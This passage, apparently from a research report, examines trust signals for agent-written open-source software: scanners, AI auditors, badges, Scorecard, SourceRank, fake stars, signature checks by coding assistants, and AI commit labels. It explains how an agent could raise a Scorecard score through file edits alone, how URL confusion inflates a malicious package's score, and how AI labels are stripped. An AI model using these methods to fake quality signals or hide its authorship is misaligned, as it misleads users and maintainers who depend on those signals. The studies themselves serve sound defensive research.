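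Scanners are most useful for flaws with a local fix. One Semgrep rule recommends replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened version, which usually means changing a line or two. Among 99 cases where that rule interrupted DeepSeek, 30 insecure programs ended up both secure and working, and the change broke only 2. DeepSeek also handled alerts about eval well, fixing 21 of 33 programs and breaking none. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23. Removing eval from a program like the calculator requires new code to interpret arithmetic, which the older model often couldn't write.

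With a capable model, the overall gain can be substantial. Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, using 1.7 times as many output tokens. However, the share that worked at all fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. It's also unclear how much the scanner contributed, because when DeepSeek criticised and rewrote its own code without a scanner, 63.5% of its programs worked and were secure. That took about 18 times the original number of tokens, so these results suggest that the scanner mainly reduced the number of tokens needed for the improvement.

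Scanners might also do better with rules adjusted for each project, since Lunghi and colleagues used only standard rules. CodeQL's false-alarm rate of 11% in the human-checked study suggests that tracing data avoids some of Semgrep's false alarms, but CodeQL still missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs there. A scanner that misses this much is still useful to a developer, who can fix each real flaw it finds, but it is much less useful to someone who sees only the final "no alerts" result.

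### Auditors that read the code

AI auditors try to find the flaws that fixed rules miss. Anthropic sells one called Claude Security. According to the company's description in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*, Claude reads the source code, follows data across files and works out how the parts interact, instead of searching for known patterns. It then gives a confidence level and steps to reproduce the problem for each finding. Such an auditor could in principle catch the flaw in the loan pages, because the names in the code and the login requirement suggest that a loan belongs to somebody.

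Published vulnerabilities show that this can work in practice. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of flaws its models have found in open-source software. One of them, in the code-hosting program Gitea, let an access key for one repository reach data in others. The record labels it "broken authorization" and lists several other flaws of the same or a similar type, along with many memory errors.

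By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, a precision of 94.2%. That is high, but it isn't directly comparable with the scanners' figures because it counts individual findings rather than whole programs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines "confirmed" generously, including duplicates of known flaws and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Five sixths of the candidates had no outside review, and they may be weaker.

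GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, put more human work into a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how it reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), sets out the steps:

1. A Microsoft security model scans the code.
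2. GitHub's Security Lab removes duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirm by hand that each problem is real and work out a fix, spending about two days on each project.
4. The maintainers receive the report privately.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had reached a released version. The six projects include Express and ImageMagick, and software connected with them gets more than 20 billion downloads a month. The projects averaged 16 reported vulnerabilities each, which suggests that heavy use alone doesn't expose every flaw.

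The drop from thousands of findings to 99 shows how much work the raw output needed before a maintainer could use it. It can't be used to calculate the model's precision, because an unknown number of the findings were duplicates. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a free service for open-source projects, skips that work for maintainers who choose to receive unreviewed reports. Anthropic argues that reports have improved and that human review has become the bottleneck. A maintainer of Netty, one of the MDASH projects, said that finding flaws was no longer the hard part and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. On that view, faster reports help only projects with time to act on them.

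Users who see a clean result need to know the auditor's recall, which is harder to measure than precision because nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real project. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Deng and colleagues' audit found an even larger share of the known flaws in the Juice Shop test application. Both results are far above what the scanners achieved on SecEvalPlus or BaxBench. But benchmarks only count flaws that are already known, and the models may have read about some of them in training, so an auditor could do considerably worse on an unfamiliar project.

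### What a clean audit would mean

Suppose the 85% recall did carry over to whole programs, and the auditor wrongly reported a flaw in 10% of secure ones. If 40 of 100 programs were insecure, 6 of those would get a clean audit, along with 54 secure programs. A program with a clean audit would therefore have a 10% chance of being insecure, compared with 40% for an unaudited one.

A clean result on the first audit could be even stronger evidence. The vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues examined had close to six flaws on average. If an auditor has an independent 85% chance of finding each of six flaws, the chance of missing them all is 0.15⁶, or about 1 in 88,000. An application with a clean first audit therefore almost certainly doesn't have six flaws.

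But an agent will normally fix what the auditor reports and then run the audit again. On average, this removes about five of the six flaws, but the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. If the second audit misses the same flaws as the first, it will report no findings. The user then sees the same result as for an application that probably had few flaws to begin with, although this one more likely than not still has at least one.

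A second audit would help more if its misses were independent of the first audit's. Each flaw would then have a 2.25% chance of escaping both audits, and the chance that at least one of the six escaped would fall to 13%. Real audits are unlikely to be that independent, particularly if they use the same model. The same problem arises when a model audits its own code. GPT-4o's repeated approval of its own faulty redirect check is a small example. Pourleyli and colleagues suggest pairing models from different families or having people check a sample of the results.

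For now, much agent-written software won't get this kind of audit from the free services. OSS Scanner accepts established projects whose security affects many users, and brand-new projects don't typically qualify, so the tool library's package would almost certainly be too small and too new. When a project does get an audit, the results may stay private for some time. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers by early November and knew of fixes for 629 of them. A project with no public security advisories may therefore have flaws that its maintainers know about but haven't yet fixed.

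## Whether badges, stars and repository scores track quality, and who acts on them

Few small packages get an audit, so the stranger who found the tool library's package has to go by the signals on its page. These help him only if projects that display them are better than projects that don't. They affect safety only if the people who install software, or the coding agents that install it for them, act on the signals.

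### Badges on npm packages

Trockman and colleagues carried out the largest test of project badges. In July 2017 they collected 294,941 npm packages, 46% of which had at least one badge. They asked maintainers what the badges were meant to signal, then looked for those qualities in the packages. For example, maintainers said that build and coverage badges showed attention to quality, so the researchers measured each package's tests. For dependency badges, they measured how far each package's dependencies lagged behind the newest releases.

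The table gives the results after adjusting for other differences between packages, such as popularity.

| Badge | Quality measured | Packages with the badge, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Build status, coverage and similar | Having any tests | Odds 18 times as high |
| Build status, coverage and similar | Size of the test suite, if there is one | 18% larger |
| Dependency status | All dependencies up to date | Odds 27% higher |
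| Version, licence, coding style | All dependencies up to date | Odds 17% higher |
| Chat and support | Time to close reported issues | 30% longer |

The first result is very strong, since odds 18 times as high would raise a package's chance of having tests from 44% to 93%. Support badges showed the opposite of the expected relationship, but only 397 of the packages in that comparison had one. The researchers also suspect that those projects handle many questions in chat, which the study couldn't measure.

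Computed badges tracked quality better than declared ones, largely because they require more to display. A coverage badge requires tests to measure, whereas a badge that welcomes contributions requires only a line of text. Computed badges also update as the project changes. When a project added its first badge of any kind, its dependencies became fresher by a factor of about 2.5, probably because maintainers tend to add badges while tidying up. The improvement then faded, but about 80% more slowly in projects whose badge tracked dependencies.

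Among the computed badges, build badges added much more to what a visitor could already see than dependency badges did. Stars, contributors and similar cues explained 4.4% of the variation in whether a package had any tests, and adding badges raised that to 22.6%. For whether a package's dependencies were all current, adding badges raised the figure only from 17.3% to 17.4%.

The study measured tests and dependencies, so it doesn't show that packages with badges had fewer exploitable flaws. It didn't account for the value on the badge, so 40% coverage counted the same as 95%. It also couldn't separate the effect of a badge from the effect of the practice behind it. By the study's standard, the tool library's build badge is a good signal because the application has tests.

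### Badges on developers' profiles

In June 2022 GitHub began putting achievement badges, which it computes from its own records, on developers' personal profiles. In *A lot of talk and a badge*, Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile (2024) followed 6,022 developers through that year and found that most of the badges conveyed very little information, although the npm evidence suggests that badges computed this way should be reliable.

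GitHub doesn't publish what the badges mean, so the researchers asked developers what quality they associated with each badge and chose a measure of it. Developers took Pull Shark, which GitHub awards for merged pull requests, as a sign of keenness to contribute code, but its holders made hardly more commits than anyone else. They took Quickdraw, awarded for closing an issue or pull request within five minutes, as a sign of promptness, but its holders were barely faster overall. Only Starstruck, awarded for owning repositories with many stars, was strongly linked to the quality developers associated with it, which was popularity, measured by followers.

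The survey produced only 31 usable answers about meaning, so some badges may track a quality the study didn't test. Starstruck's success is also nearly automatic, since stars and followers both measure popularity. Still, the study shows that computing a badge accurately doesn't make it a good measure of quality. Quickdraw correctly records that a developer once closed an issue or pull request within five minutes of its opening, but one quick close is poor evidence of how that person usually works. Another badge, YOLO, goes to developers who merge a pull request without code review, and 1,324 developers in the sample had it.

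### How Scorecard produces its number

OpenSSF Scorecard's overall score is an average of 18 checks, weighted by risk. The weights are 10 for critical risk, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low, according to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022). Scorecard records an inconclusive check as −1 and doesn't count it against the project.

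Many checks look for a file or a setting. In the version Zahan and colleagues describe, the security policy check looks for a file named SECURITY.md and the licence check for a file with a conventional name. Others test whether a tool keeps dependencies updated, whether the automated workflows have read-only permissions, and whether scripts specify the exact versions of what they download.

A coding agent can change all five of these by editing text files. If every check returns a result, the 18 weights add up to 105 and these five to 27.5. Taking them from 0 to 10 therefore raises the overall score by

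10 × 27.5 / 105 ≈ 2.6 points

Some of these edits reduce risk. Read-only permissions, for instance, limit what an attacker can do through the build system. But an agent could make all these edits to the tool library's repository without changing the loan pages.

Other checks are harder to satisfy quickly. The Maintained check measures whether a project is at least 90 days old and still active. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which 75.9% of packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python, scored 0 on it. However, one way to pass the 2022 code review check was for someone other than the committer to merge the change, so a maintainer who merged an agent's work unread could get credit for reviewing it. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) notes that Scorecard doesn't assess the quality of reviews.

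The main self-certified part of Scorecard is the check for an OpenSSF Best Practices badge, which has passing, silver and gold levels. The tool library's volunteer earned this badge by filling in a checklist, mostly on her own word. Scorecard gives the check its lowest weight, so a false answer on the checklist can change the overall score by about a quarter of a point at most. Anyone who looks only at the badge relies much more on the maintainer's word.

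Low Scorecard scores are normal for open-source software. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* reports an average score of 3.5 across 3,248 research software repositories, against a recommended minimum of 7. Earlier data gave averages of about 4.8 for both npm and PyPI, though those scores came from an older, more lenient version of Scorecard. A user who required a score of 7 would have to reject most open-source software.

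### Scorecard and vulnerabilities

The two main studies of whether high-scoring projects have fewer vulnerabilities seem to contradict each other. Zahan and colleagues found that, among 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, each extra point on Scorecard was associated with half a vulnerability more. Three years later, Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, found that npm packages with higher scores had fewer vulnerabilities.

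The earlier result is surprising but weak. The overall score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and models using the individual checks explained at most 12%. Popularity could explain the direction of the relationship, because the packages averaged 72 million downloads and widely used software attracts people who look for flaws and report them. The sample also contained only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it couldn't show whether good practices keep a package from having any.

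Zahan and Williams studied about 146,000 packages, adjusting for age, size, downloads, developer activity and number of dependencies. They also compared packages that were similar in these respects but had different practices. Higher scores still went with fewer vulnerabilities and faster dependency updates. The link between scores and how quickly projects replaced dependencies that had known vulnerabilities was less clear, and the matched comparison suggested that differences between the projects explained much of it.

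The studies also counted different things. The first counted all reported vulnerabilities, including those already fixed, while the second counted only those still open in the project or its dependencies. A popular, well-run project that had fixed all 20 vulnerabilities reported over the years would look bad in the first study and perfect in the second. An obscure project that nobody has examined would also look perfect in the second study, as long as its dependencies were up to date.

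On this evidence, a high Scorecard result is a fair sign that a project deals with known problems, but much weaker evidence about unknown ones. Both studies compared scores with vulnerabilities that were already public, so neither tested whether scores predict later discoveries. Testing that would require recording the scores first, tracking which vulnerabilities people found afterward, and allowing for how hard they searched each project.

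### Borrowing another project's reputation

SourceRank, the score from Libraries.io, also combines 18 measures, but it adds points instead of averaging. A package gets a point for having a README, for instance, and another for reaching version 1.0.0. It also gets points for stars and contributors, but each extra point requires many more of them.

*SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could raise the score of a malicious package. The easiest method is to list somebody else's repository as the package's source. Libraries.io doesn't check that the package came from there, so the package inherits that project's README, stars and contributors. The researchers call this URL confusion, and it affects 5 of the 18 measures.

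Three malicious packages they found pointed to a sample project that the PyPI maintainers provide as a template. That repository has over 5,000 stars and over 50 contributors. SourceRank awards the base-10 logarithm of the stars and half the logarithm of the contributors, so the borrowed repository is worth roughly

3 + log₁₀(5,000) + ½ log₁₀(50) ≈ 3 + 3.7 + 0.8 = 7.5 points

A package gets the 3 points for having basic information, a repository and a README. By changing one address and adding a short description and some keywords, the attacker can raise the package's score to nearly 7.75, the average for harmless packages.

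To test SourceRank, Montaruli and colleagues collected everything uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. They had scores for 48,456 harmless packages and 210 malicious ones. The malicious packages averaged 3.46, so the score carries some information, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The 15 malicious packages that used URL confusion averaged 10, higher than the harmless average.

The researchers then looked for the cutoff that separated the groups with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only when both are perfect. The best cutoff scored 14.87%. SourceRank had scored 94.5% on an older collection of packages.

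Part of that drop comes from the lower share of malicious packages, which was about half in the older collection but only 0.4% in the new one. A bigger reason is that SourceRank subtracts five points when a registry removes a package. Registries had already removed the malicious packages in the older collection, so the score partly reflected those removals. In the new sample, Libraries.io had marked only 6 of the 210 as removed after five months. When the researchers applied the missing penalties by hand, the F1 score rose to 80%. This gain doesn't help users, because they can no longer install a package once the registry has removed it.

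This was a test for malware, and a harmless package can still have serious vulnerabilities. But it shows that a score can look accurate in hindsight and be nearly useless when somebody has to decide. The researchers also say that URL confusion is spreading, from 4.2% of malicious packages in the older collection to 7.0% in the new one. That increase is uncertain, because the new collection has only 15 such cases and the two collections were assembled in different ways.

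### Fake stars

Stars are easier to manipulate because people can buy them for as little as ten cents each. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of star buying.

Their program, StarScout, looks for accounts that star a single repository and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that keep starring the same repositories within the same 30 days. The second pattern occurs when a seller uses one pool of accounts for many customers. StarScout found about six million suspicious stars. Fake accounts sometimes star well-known projects as camouflage, so the researchers kept only repositories that had a sudden spike of suspicious stars and where those stars made up a substantial share of the total. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million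 suspicious stars.

Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, so the researchers tested StarScout indirectly. It caught 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. The researchers also found that 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Both results suggest that most of the suspicions are right, though GitHub may delete a repository for other reasons, such as piracy.

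Suspected fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars given in a month. But in July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had a suspected fake-star campaign, so someone browsing repositories with a recent burst of stars would often have come across one.

Developers would not normally consider using most of these repositories. Judging by their names, most of the deleted ones were malware posing as pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of all the repositories with campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days. Only 229 had packages in a registry such as npm or PyPI, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Among the repositories that were not deleted, though, AI-related projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

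He and colleagues also found that fake stars helped to promote a repository for less than two months and then hurt it.

### Older findings and agent-written projects

Nearly all of this evidence describes software that people wrote. Trockman and colleagues' packages date from 2017 and Calefato and colleagues' profiles from 2022. The fake-star data and the SourceRank sample both end in December 2024. None of these studies analyzes agent-written projects separately, so they can't show whether the old correlations still hold for such projects.

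Some of these signals probably still track quality, at least in theory. An agent can write the tests, set up the automated run and add the badge in one session, so packages with build badges should still nearly always have tests. But the wider conclusions that people drew from the badge may no longer hold. Maintainers told Trockman and colleagues that it showed that an experienced developer had written the code, or that the code was "built with love". A badge that an agent adds by default is little evidence of either.

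Badges about dependencies may remain more reliable, because the service keeps recalculating them after the agent has finished. A project generated in a week and then abandoned should eventually show outdated dependencies. But an automatic updating tool can keep the badge green when nobody is maintaining the code. Repeating the npm study on agent-written packages would help settle this, especially if it measured security with exploits or tests as well as counting test files.

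### What happened when researchers bought stars

Manipulating a signal does harm only if somebody acts on it, and developers disagree about whether they do. In Trockman and colleagues' survey, 88% of maintainers regarded badges as an indicator of quality, compared with 53% of contributors. Of the contributors, 61% said badges didn't affect which projects they worked on, though people can be wrong about what influences them.

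Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested this directly in 2023 by faking popularity. They randomly chose 100 of 622 packages that had just appeared on PyPI. People they knew starred all 100, and the researchers also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them. A typical package in the first group ended up with 20 more stars than the untreated packages, most of which had none, and a typical package in the second ended up with 69 more.

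Neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the packages without extra stars at any of five points up to October. The researchers also found no effect on copies of the repository, pull requests or reported issues, and the fake stars attracted no genuine ones. The median star count for the packages with bought stars later fell from about 70 to 22, so GitHub seems to have eventually noticed.

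In the second, much larger experiment, the researchers took 23,965 PyPI packages and used a script to download 4,823 of them 100 times each. The gap in median downloads between the packages with inflated counts and the others stayed at 72 to 75 over the following four months. It should have grown if people choose packages because others have downloaded them. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.1 downloads a day for a typical package.

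The estimate is much less precise for the average package because a few extremely popular packages dominate the average, so the data can't rule out a total gain of hundreds of thousands of downloads. An attacker may also need only one victim, and no experiment of this kind could detect a single company that installed the wrong package.

Shen and colleagues suggest that developers ignore star counts because a bad choice will cause them problems later. They point to an earlier experiment in which fake upvotes on a news site raised later ratings for some topics but not for IT. Another possible explanation is that hardly anyone saw the numbers, since the typical package in the download experiment started with only about 20 downloads. The experiments show that a modest boost doesn't help an obscure package, but not that a developer comparing two packages would ignore 5,000 stars on one of them.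 Real campaigns can also be larger and last longer.

The result conflicts less than it first appears to with the brief promotional effect that He and colleagues found. They measured attention on GitHub, and people can star or visit a repository without installing anything from it.

### Whether coding assistants check before installing

When an agent installs a package, there may be nobody looking at its page. In principle, agents could make trust signals more useful, because they can check a cryptographic signature in seconds. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether agents make such checks.

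Shan chose six real research projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing, and made nine versions of each. One had no added signals. Four had one valid signal each:

- a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a piece of software
- a signed release
- a build attestation, like the one on the tool library's package
- a statement of which channels and accounts speak for the project

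In two more versions, the signature or attestation came from the wrong issuer, as could happen after an attacker takes over a project. One version had all four valid signals, and in the last, the project's own records were inconsistent with one another.

An assistant then received a copy and a request to install it. Shan tested three models in two kinds of harness, the program that passes a model its task and runs its commands. Only one kind asked for approval before each command. Shan fixed the plan and the main statistical test in advance, and scored the trials from logs of what the assistants did, not from the assistants' own accounts.

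In 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened at least one of the signals before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify one. The last three rows of the table come from a smaller supplement that tested more capable models, using only the versions with no signals or all four.

| Model | Trials | Opened a signal first | Verified a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
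| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Since nobody verified anything, a forged signature worked as well as a genuine one. Build attestations did best of the four signals, with 4 openings in 192 trials, but that is too few openings to rank the signals. All four together led to no openings in the main trials. Asking for approval didn't help either, with 3 openings in the harness that asked and 6 in the other. But a script granted every request, so the trials don't show what would happen if a person refused.

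More expensive models were no more careful about this. Claude Fable 5 cost about a dollar per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet, and never opened a signal. It did refuse to install in 6 of its 50 trials, compared with 4 of 360 for Sonnet, so it may have been more cautious without being more thorough. Its run ended 22 trials early because it reached Shan's spending limit. With so few trials, its true rate of opening signals could be as high as 7%, and GPT-5.6's could be as high as 5%.

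The 0.5% rate partly reflects the choice of models. Qwen, a small model that ran on a laptop-class chip, accounts for 1,200 of the 1,920 trials. It finished in about two steps on average and never explored the project far enough to find a signal. Without Qwen, the rate is 9 in 720, or 1.25%. No assistant opened anything in the unmodified copies, but this comparison is weak evidence because those copies had no added signals to open. None of the 2,114 trials included any verification, and that result doesn't depend on the choice of models or on the comparison.

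The set-up may also have discouraged checking. The assistants already had the project's files, so they had less reason to check where the files came from than if they had fetched a package from a registry. The containers had no network access, and about two thirds of the installation commands failed, mostly because the assistant couldn't download other software the project needed. Shan also used only one prompt in each harness, and an assistant whose instructions mention signatures might behave differently.

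Shan cites a study of mainstream packages in which Bagmar and Saraf tested seven models in four harnesses. They found that none of the combinations detected when a package version had known vulnerabilities. According to Shan's earlier work, research software also gives assistants little to check. Of 30 projects that Shan verified by hand, two published signed releases, one had an attestation, and none had a bill of materials.

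Shan concludes that the harness should verify signatures and attestations before every installation, instead of leaving the model to decide whether to check them. This is plausible because a fixed step would run whether or not the model initiated it, but Shan has not yet tested such a harness.

These assistants also had no choice of package, so the trials did not test whether stars and badges influence which package an agent picks. Shen and colleagues propose an experiment that would give coding agents several packages to choose from and vary the star and download counts. It would avoid the ethical problem of their own experiments, which misled real developers on a live site. They suspect that agents may be easier to sway than people, because an agent that installs software with little supervision lacks the scrutiny that might protect a human developer from fake popularity.

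## How completely AI labels record who wrote the code

To repeat the badge studies on agent-written projects, researchers would need to know which projects agents wrote. Maintainers who want to check agents' work more closely and the stranger looking at the tool library's package have the same problem. They mostly have to rely on AI labels, and by July 2026 only about one commit in twenty to the most widely used open-source packages had one.

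### What a label looks like

The tool library's history lists the agent as the author and the volunteer as co-author, which is how GitHub labels its own agent's work. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) adds that each commit message links to a record of what the agent did.

If the volunteer had used Claude Code on her own computer, she would normally be the author, and the commit message would end with a line like this:

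`Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6`

Some AI labels are trailers, which are lines at the end of a commit message. By default, Claude Code adds a trailer naming the active model and puts "Generated with Claude Code" in the pull request's description. The Linux kernel project asks contributors for a different trailer, `Assisted-by: LLM`. Other labels are outside the commit history, such as a checkbox on a pull request form or a notice in a README.

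| Label | Who usually adds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's account as author | The hosting platform | Somebody commits the same code from their own account |
| Co-Authored-By trailer | The coding tool | Somebody changes a setting or edits the message |
| Assisted-by trailer | The contributor, or an agent told to add it | The contributor leaves it out |
| Line or checkbox in a pull request | The tool or the contributor | It stays on the hosting site when somebody copies the code |
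| Code comment or README notice | The developer | Somebody deletes it |

Removing a label takes little effort. Claude Code users can turn off all attribution in a settings file. Codex users can do the same, and as of March a company's administrators could not prevent it, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026). The author's name is also a setting. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) explains how to make the commit history show "Claude Code" as the author, but a developer can just as easily put their own name on the agent's work.

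Labels can also disappear by accident. Many projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which can drop the trailers that credit an AI agent. npm packages don't normally include the commit history, so unless the README mentions AI, a user would have to find the repository and look through its commits.

### How many commits have a label

In the year to 29 July 2026, 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) had an explicit AI label in the GitHub repositories behind the most widely used packages from 16 registries. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

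The analyst firm RedMonk got a much lower figure. RedMonk's *Who’s Writing Open Source Code?* covers about 24,000 commits to 15 projects in the first half of 2026 and puts the share with a label at under 1%. RedMonk counted only commits with an agent as author or an AI tool as co-author. The larger count also included Assisted-by trailers and formats specific to particular tools. Applying both sets of rules to both groups of projects, over the same six months, shows which difference matters more:

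| Projects | RedMonk's two kinds of label | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| Repositories behind widely used packages | 3.57% | 4.13% |

Changing which projects are counted adds about three percentage points, compared with about half a point from counting more kinds of label. RedMonk favoured projects written in C, a language common in operating systems and other low-level software. RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* reports that bans on AI-written code are concentrated in that kind of project. This may help explain the low rate. The larger group has many smaller, newer and company-run projects.

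Even in the larger group, most active repositories had no labelled commits all year, and ten repositories accounted for 41% of the total. The rate for NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, was 6.84% with Microsoft's own repositories and 0.88% without them. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to any particular project.

Nearly all the growth came from trailers and similar notes that credit AI with helping. Agents were listed as the author of about 0.4% of commits at both the start and the end of the year. Claude Code's co-author trailers rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March. Anthropic released two new models in February, so developers were probably using the tool more, but RedMonk points out that these counts can't separate increased use from increased labelling.

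### Why some tools leave more labels

Claude Code accounts for 57% of the labels in the larger count, Copilot for 28% and Codex for 1.4%. Codex's share is surprisingly low, since it wrote most of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's comparison of agents with people. Those pull requests were older and came from a different set of repositories, but the tools' default settings could also explain much of the difference.

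*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) reports a similar contrast: 80.5% of commits that mentioned Claude explicitly credited it with generating or helping with the work, compared with 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. Both percentages cover only commits that mentioned the tool, so the study can't show how much of their Copilot-assisted work developers disclose.

Kraishan found his 14,300 commits by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools and similar terms, taking up to 1,000 results for each. This search would normally miss a developer who used Copilot without mentioning it, but would include a commit described as "Adding Copilot support" even if a person had written every line. Of the Copilot commits, 89.4% mentioned the tool without crediting it. Kraishan also reports "widespread AI usage" in 95.2% of commits, but that figure mainly reflects the search terms. Although he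 says he required at least 100 stars, by his own figures 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer.

Kraishan attributes the contrast between Claude and Copilot to different cultures around the tools. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code signs its work by default. This default also raises Claude Code's share of the Vibe Security Radar's list.

Some labels also refer to something other than the code, so they don't show who wrote it. In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched 14,785 established repositories for mentions of ChatGPT or Copilot and checked the results by hand. They found 1,292 genuine mentions in 156 repositories. Of these, 1,008 came from one project, where Copilot had written the pull request descriptions.

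### Labels on code that people wrote

Some labels are false, so RedMonk isn't quite right that its count can only be too low. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default in VS Code, its widely used code editor, so that it credited Copilot as co-author whenever a developer had used any AI feature. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that the credit also appeared on commits by developers who had turned those features off. VS Code added it after they had finished the commit message, so they could not remove it first. A Microsoft developer apologised, and the company reversed the change.

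3GPP, the mobile phone standards body, set out to remove one of these labels from its records in *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*. But the bug probably had little effect on the larger count. Excluding commits by Copilot's own agent account, fewer than 250 of the labels counted named Copilot, and many of those may be correct.

### What projects ask contributors to disclose

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 118. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage or ban them. The paper also reports that 51% require disclosure and 74% require a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the work and takes responsibility for it.

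OpenClaw, the open-source AI assistant, has one of the most permissive policies: "AI PRs [pull requests] are first-class citizens here." The image editor Aseprite has the opposite policy: "We're not going to merge code generated by AI or co-authored by AI."

OpenClaw also asks contributors to disclose their use of AI, but the Vibe Security Radar's founder found few traces of AI left in the project's history. A policy that welcomes AI therefore doesn't guarantee a complete record. Under Aseprite's rule, an honest label would get the work rejected, so contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI. A reader of Aseprite's history can't tell whether contributors followed the rule or left off the label.

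The 51% figure covers only projects with a policy and represents 60 of the 1,000 repositories, or 6%. Hora and Robbes may have missed some policies because they looked mainly in contribution guides. They also counted Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, as requiring disclosure, although its policy only encourages disclosure. Other projects ask for disclosure when AI's contribution was "significant" or "substantial" and leave contributors to decide what that means.

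The Linux kernel shows how hard it is to get contributors to label AI-assisted code. According to the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" trailer if AI helped, and only humans may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, counted 31 commits with the "Assisted-by" trailer in Linux 7.0 and 105 among the more than 12,000 changes waiting for the next version, or under 1%. LWN said that many contributors were leaving the trailer out when they should include it.

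Kernel developers also disagree about what the label is for. The original format named the tool and the model. Brauner (2026), a kernel developer, complained that this turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies, and said that few people beyond the core contributors bothered to disclose. He preferred to drop the requirement, but proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" if it had to stay. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* reported that the project had adopted that wording by September. The label is voluntary, and trivial uses of AI don't need one. Debian, which distributes a popular version of Linux, voted in August to allow AI-assisted contributions and make disclosure optional.

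### Whether unlabelled AI code can be detected

A reliable detector of AI-generated code would make voluntary labels less important. Xiao and colleagues say such code is virtually impossible to distinguish from human-written code without other context, but they start from this assumption and did not test a detector.

Even a fairly accurate detector would face the same base-rate problem as the computer-intrusion alarms Axelsson studied. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written commits and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 50 of 1,000 commits are AI-written, it flags 45 of them along with about 48 human commits, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 500 are AI-written, it flags 450 of them and only 25 human commits. To know how far to trust a flag, a maintainer would first need a good estimate of how common AI-written code is, which the labels don't provide.

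Many commits also have no single correct label, because a person may rewrite half of an agent's draft, or an agent may finish a function that a person started. A detector might accurately classify the style of the finished code, but its label could still be a poor description of how the code was written.

Other traces can suggest that a project uses agents. Developers often give agents standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Of the 5,682 repositories behind the widely used packages, 353 had such a file in July 2026, and 125 of those had no labelled commits in the previous year. Some of the 125 probably contain unlabelled agent-written code, but the file doesn't show which commits an agent wrote, or whether anyone used an agent at all.

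Commit size is a weaker clue to who wrote the code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that commits made with agents were larger than those by people alone, but people also make large changes. The companies that run the tools have much better evidence in their usage records, which outsiders can't normally see.

### What a missing label means

How much a missing label should reassure someone depends on how common AI-written code is. Let a be the share of commits that are AI-written and d the share that have a label, and assume that every label is correct. Then

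P(AI-written | no label) = (a − d) / (1 − d)

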